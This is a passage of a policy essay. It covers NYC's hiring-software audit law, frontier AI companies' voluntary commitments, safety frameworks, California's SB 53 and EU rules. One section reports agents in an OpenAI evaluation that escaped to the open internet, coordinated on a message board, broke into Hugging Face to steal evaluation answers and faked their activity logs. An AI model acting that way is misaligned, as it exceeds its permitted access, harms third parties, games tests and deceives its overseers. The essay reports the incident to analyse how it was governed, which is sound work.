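- It may use the software only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
- It must publish a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results.
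- It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the software and which qualifications or characteristics the software will assess.

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a tool in use all year could cost an employer about $547,500 at the top rate. Applicants cannot sue under this law over a missing audit, so the penalties depend on the department.

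### Calculating the impact ratio

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. With invented numbers:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Impact ratio | 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.00 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |

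American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. This software's ratio, 0.67, is well below that. But Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, so the employer may go on using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply. If W3C had written its contrast rule this way, websites would have to publish their contrast ratios but would not have to meet a minimum.

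The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups and for the 14 combinations of race and sex, which makes 23 ratios in a full audit. The combinations can reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the broader groups. In one of the department's examples, where software scores applicants for "culture fit", women have a ratio of 0.82 and Asian applicants 0.65, but Asian women have 0.33.

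But that last figure is based on 12 people, and a ratio does not reflect sample size. If the invented employer had selected 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.89. The department has set no requirement for statistical significance.

Software that only scores applicants needs a different calculation, because it doesn't select anyone. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants and compares those shares. But employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, but the impact ratio in the audit is still 1.00.

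### When a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

A compliance rate of about 5% looks terrible, but the study can't show how many of the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and only some of them involve a violation:

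| Why an audit or notice might be missing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its software is covered |
| It has decided that its software is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit and is keeping it private | Yes |
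| It sends its notices by e-mail or post | Not for the notice, but the audit must be online |
| It has put the documents where few people will find them | Probably, since the audit must be conspicuous |

A missing bias audit does not by itself show that a New York employer broke the law, whereas a large online shop in Czechia is in violation if it has no accessibility statement. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the New York law didn't apply to them, and some may well have been right. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not covered.

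Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues argue that companies may therefore find it safer to ignore the city's law. The maximum penalties alone don't make this true, and hiding an audit makes sense mainly because the city is unlikely to find out. In 2023 a company paid $365,000 to settle the first federal case of algorithmic hiring bias, which is less than the city could in theory collect in a year.

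Interviews with auditors suggest that some employers do hide their audits. Lara Groves and colleagues conducted the interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), and Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it. Auditors also thought that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet in the published reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began. The auditors' accounts are second-hand and concern unnamed clients, but auditors have little reason to make their own customers look worse.

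Wright and colleagues' main proposal is to define the software the law covers by its purpose. Any program that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer claimed to give the results. Applicants would also have the same protection at every company that uses the same program, which is not the case now.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit.

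In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is reasonably consistent with the other study's finding of nine low ratios out of 386, which counts ratios rather than audits. If 2.3% of ratios are low, an audit with 23 ratios has about a 42% chance of containing at least one low ratio (1 − (377/386)²³). The two studies also examined different sets of audits. Still, the two figures give readers very different impressions of how fair the software is.

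Missing data matter more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those included in the calculation. Suppose another 50 people had applied to the invented employer without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 30 out of 200, or 0.15. If it selected them all, the rate would be 80 out of 200, or 0.40. With the men's rate at 0.30, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33.

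By this method, 70% of the published ratios for which the calculation was possible could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. The department doesn't let auditors guess the missing race or sex data from other information.

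An employer with too few records may have its software audited on "test data", and 16% of the reports relied on such data. The department set no requirements for it so that better methods could develop. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Groups given random scores will usually have about equal results, however the software scores actual applicants.

Even an audit that uses real records may not reflect the employer that publishes it. Employers that use the same software can pool their data, so the audit on one company's website may be based mostly on other companies' applicants. If one company with a high cut-off score rejects far more women than the rest, the pooled figures could hide the difference. Readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the company that published the audit.

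The law also leaves auditors to decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed, because a vendor usually controls the software and the auditor's client is often only a customer. Some results don't follow the formula. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

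Companies still advertised good results. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its features were free of any bias. These claims come close to symbolic compliance, though an employer that buys an audit in good faith may believe them.

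A legal minimum ratio would stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.67 and continuing to use the software. But the law would need stricter data requirements first, because under the present rules a minimum would also reward employers that used random scores or chose a convenient period. Gerchick and colleagues also propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using the software, which would save inspectors from searching hundreds of websites.

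### Employers that stopped using the software

The law did change what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided hiring software even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools, but no longer for jobs in New York.

It is hard to say whether applicants gained from this. A recruiter who reads CVs without software may be more biased than the program, but no law makes the employer calculate an impact ratio for the recruiter. Published audits give no figures for human recruiters either, so applicants can't use them to compare the two. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers discuss what their tools do. That seems plausible for employers that commission an audit, but such discussions leave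 no public record.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called it "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors and how the companies had posted the results.

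The 32 names came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out many of these bias audits. All 32 companies had therefore published something, so the review could not catch an employer that had hidden its audit or never commissioned one.

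The city relied mainly on complaints to catch those employers, and it received very few. When state auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

Better call handling would only partly solve this. The department asks complainants to give the name and type of the software and explain the suspected violation. Applicants normally learn about the software from the employer's notice, so those who received no notice are unlikely to have these details.

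The city replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But with so few complaints getting through and no way to tell from outside which employers are covered, it would have seen little evidence even if violations were widespread. The department fully accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits and consult the city's technology office. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to develop ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

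Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. Its first initiatives under Levine dealt with other matters, such as subscriptions and the pay of food delivery couriers, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. In the autumn Levine set out a plan for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

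Lawyers are taking the change seriously. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. If the department asked for these lists and how much weight each employer gives its software, it could begin to distinguish employers with nothing to audit from those hiding an audit. It has already agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate.

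## The voluntary commitments of frontier AI developers

New York City tells employers which figures to publish about their hiring software. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, started out by writing their own safety rules and judging for themselves whether they had kept them. In July 2023 seven of these companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

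- test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could use to run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-made pictures and sound so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks of AI to society
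- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign it without committing to anything for its existing products. In September, the White House widened the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept their promises.

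### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories from outside, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each of which a company either met or did not.

One commitment, for example, includes "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned this into four indicators. Only Google and Inflection met the one on teams, which required a company to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks.

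Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, so the scores depend a good deal on judgement. The whole team discussed the rest until everyone agreed.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

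A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Companies had promised to report publicly on just one of the eight commitments, and a detailed description of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company with poor security from one with good security that it doesn't disclose, just as they can't tell why a New York employer has no published audit. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the zeros on weight security, because at least one company had published adequate evidence for each of the three indicators.

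High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% for marking AI-made pictures and sound, but only seven of them made models that produce such content, and others got full scores because they had none to mark. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps without deducting points for harmful ones, and they did not use leaks or news reports.

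The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, and these companies already had commercial reasons to test their models. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first companies to sign were those whose business already fitted the commitments. They recommended that signatories report after six months on what they had done for each commitment, so that the public could see which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

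### Three editions of a transparency index

A score that researchers repeat every year can show change, if the questions stay the same. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare its three editions:

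| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Companies | Indicators | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | The original 100 | They searched public sources |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | The original 100 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 40 | 13 | A new 100 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched for the other six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new reports, in which companies disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is good evidence that an outside score can get companies to disclose more, at least if they agree to take part.

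The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the indicators because the industry had changed. They now ask, for example, what a model cost to build and how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to measure its abilities, which no company adequately discloses. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore lose points. The set of companies changed as well, and one of the newcomers, Elon Musk's xAI, scored only 14. To separate these effects, someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

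The drops in individual companies' scores are more informative. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new questions could easily explain the three smallest drops, but they can't easily explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral's drop is probably due in part to its not submitting a report in 2025, although Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost little. Meta took part and still lost half its score, so it probably became more secretive.

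The clearest sign of retreat, though a small one, comes from AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although the index still covered all three.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, so the largest developers' low scores are partly a choice. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy than consumers do. Wan and colleagues think the best-known developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

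### Safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. For instance, a framework might require the company to strengthen its defences against theft before releasing a model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

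The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded these frameworks among other safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts did the grading.

| Company | Grade for its safety framework | What the reviewers said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | The most detailed framework, but the company had retreated from its promise to pause |
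| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unclear who makes decisions, and no audit |
| Meta | C- | Thresholds undisclosed, and the board has no power over releases |
| xAI | D | Nobody has clear authority to act when a model crosses a threshold |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D- | No published framework, but some credit for safety teams |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F | No published framework |

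The reviewers also complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what test result would require a company to act. W3C had the same problem in 1999, when it called for "sufficient contrast" without giving a number.

The grades are informed opinions. The reviewers decided for themselves how to weight the evidence, and the institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. Another part of the index considers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so the overall grades partly measure agreement with that position. The grades for frameworks are less open to this objection because they concern what the documents contain.

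### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a promise to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. It says only that the company will consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". By this argument, a company that stops alone loses money and influence, and another developer, who may be less careful, releases the dangerous model anyway.

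Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, gave a less obvious reason. Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, which created great pressure to conclude that no model had crossed one. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's own safety tests less trustworthy.

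The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this retreat in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not accept commitments that reduced their returns. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic's decision had undermined safety frameworks at every company. According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. If each company will hold back only when the others do, none is obliged to do so first.

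The critics have a good answer to Karnofsky. Pressure on the people who run the tests is a reason to have outsiders run them, and Anthropic could have arranged that without giving up the promise. Kaplan's argument is harder to dismiss. Gallagher partly accepts it, writing that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, which is a reason to have a rule that binds every developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause that would bind competitors too, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under the same terms that everyone could verify. The proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

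### Disputed releases

Gallagher's group also looks for releases that seem to break a company's framework. Three recent cases led to disputes:

| Release | What the framework says | What happened | The company's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | xAI will not release a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | The model scored 71.9%, a week after xAI published the rule | The rule doesn't apply to a model for writing code |
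| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A model with "High" ability in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour | OpenAI gave the model that rating, but admitted that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Google's updated Deep Think, February 2026 | Google evaluates any update that brings a material increase in performance | The score on a reasoning test rose from 31.1% to 84.6%, and Google pointed to its evaluation of the older model | Deep Think ran on the older model, and extra tests had shown it was safe |

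xAI's rule has a number in it, so anyone could see that the model was over the limit, and the company could argue only about which models the rule covered. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. OpenAI's case turns on a disputed sentence. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the sentence was clear. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure whether a model can work alone for long periods, so under its own reading the company could hardly ever establish that the rule applied.

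Google's case depends on which model Deep Think was running on, and only Google knows that for certain. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new evaluation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

A group that searches for violations will report the cases that look bad, so these three can't show how often companies break their frameworks. They do show that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. Mittelstadt warned that general principles hide disagreements about what they require. Technically detailed frameworks have the same weakness when the company alone judges whether it has complied.

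### California's SB 53

California was the first state to give these documents legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish on its website, and then follow, a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. After a critical safety incident, the developer has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if it believes people are in imminent danger, according to CalMatters (2025). The law protects employees who assess such risks if they report problems. Developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter duties.

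SB 53 doesn't set out how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Smith and Mosier also wanted each Air Force contractor to write its own rules, but they expected the customer to review them, whereas SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to review developers' rules.

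It is also hard to find out whether a developer follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late changes weakened the bill by cutting the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and letting developers report the risks of models they use internally to the state in confidence. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

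Defenders of the law reply that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards. WCAG gives some support to this view. Its contrast threshold has lasted because the human eye doesn't change, while W3C's rules about the browsers of 1999 quickly became outdated. But the difficulty of deciding what standards should say doesn't explain why nobody should check whether companies follow their own.

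### One company, two documents

A company that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to promise less in it. A cautious lawyer will recommend "we will consider appropriate safeguards" instead of "we will not release a model that passes this test more than 20% of the time", because only the numerical promise can be broken.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but it wrote a separate document to comply with the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the company published this Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to specific safeguards at each one, so the legally binding document is vaguer than the voluntary policy.

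Gallagher sees this as a company minimising its legal duties. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic can keep an ambitious policy and revise it often only if a mistake doesn't expose it to a fine. Both may be true. In practice, an auditor who checked Anthropic against its statutory document would probably find that it complied, but would learn little about whether the company follows the policy it is known for.

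The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law, because SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company that publicly described a safeguard it had never built could be violating the law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models. AI agents running on the models found a software flaw, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate and that 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation.

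California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the attack did not meet the threshold for one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises what developers have to report:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents, but nobody died or was hurt, and legislators had narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage to incidents that cause actual harm. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The law covers some dangerous deception by models, but it excludes what happens during an evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

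The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The company also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate. But it let them review only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. At a hearing in August, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

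The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, later asked California to strengthen SB 53. This is consistent with Kaplan's point about competition, since a company loses less from a strict rule if its competitors have to follow it too.

A framework may also have affected what one company did. Less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune (2026)). That is how a framework is supposed to work. But this is OpenAI's own account, and the company might have paused the work without a framework because it had just had a very public failure.

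California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, both older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

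The court has not yet ruled on any of this. If the state wins its claim about the public assurances, breaking a voluntary promise could become costly even if no law specifically covers that promise, much as advertising law applied to accessiBe's claims about its overlay. Companies might then keep their promises, or promise less. Bonta has also joined a state senator in proposing a bill to slow the development of advanced AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

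### Europe's code of practice and the postponed duties

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois requires outside evaluations, which California made optional. The European Union goes further than any American state, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS.

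The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on everyone who sells general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) in Europe. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet those duties, and signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories with the most powerful models have to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. Besides mass deaths and billion-dollar losses, the code covers large-scale manipulation, violations of people's rights and disruption of infrastructure.

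The AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover from August 2026. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency than non-signatories, mostly because they said more about how people may use their models. But the signatories may already have been more open, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Mistral, a French company, had not published a safety framework by June 2026. If its models are powerful enough to need one, what it does next will be a reasonable test of whether the fines matter.

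The act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies were due to start meeting most of the duties for these uses on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The American government had also postponed its web accessibility rule for cities, four days before the deadline.

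One fair argument for the European delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. A bank can't easily show that its lending software is accurate and unbiased enough until someone defines what is enough. Until December 2027, a bank that publishes the principle "our lending is fair" can keep deciding for itself the matters that the AI Act's high-risk rules would have required it to document, although older laws against discrimination still apply.
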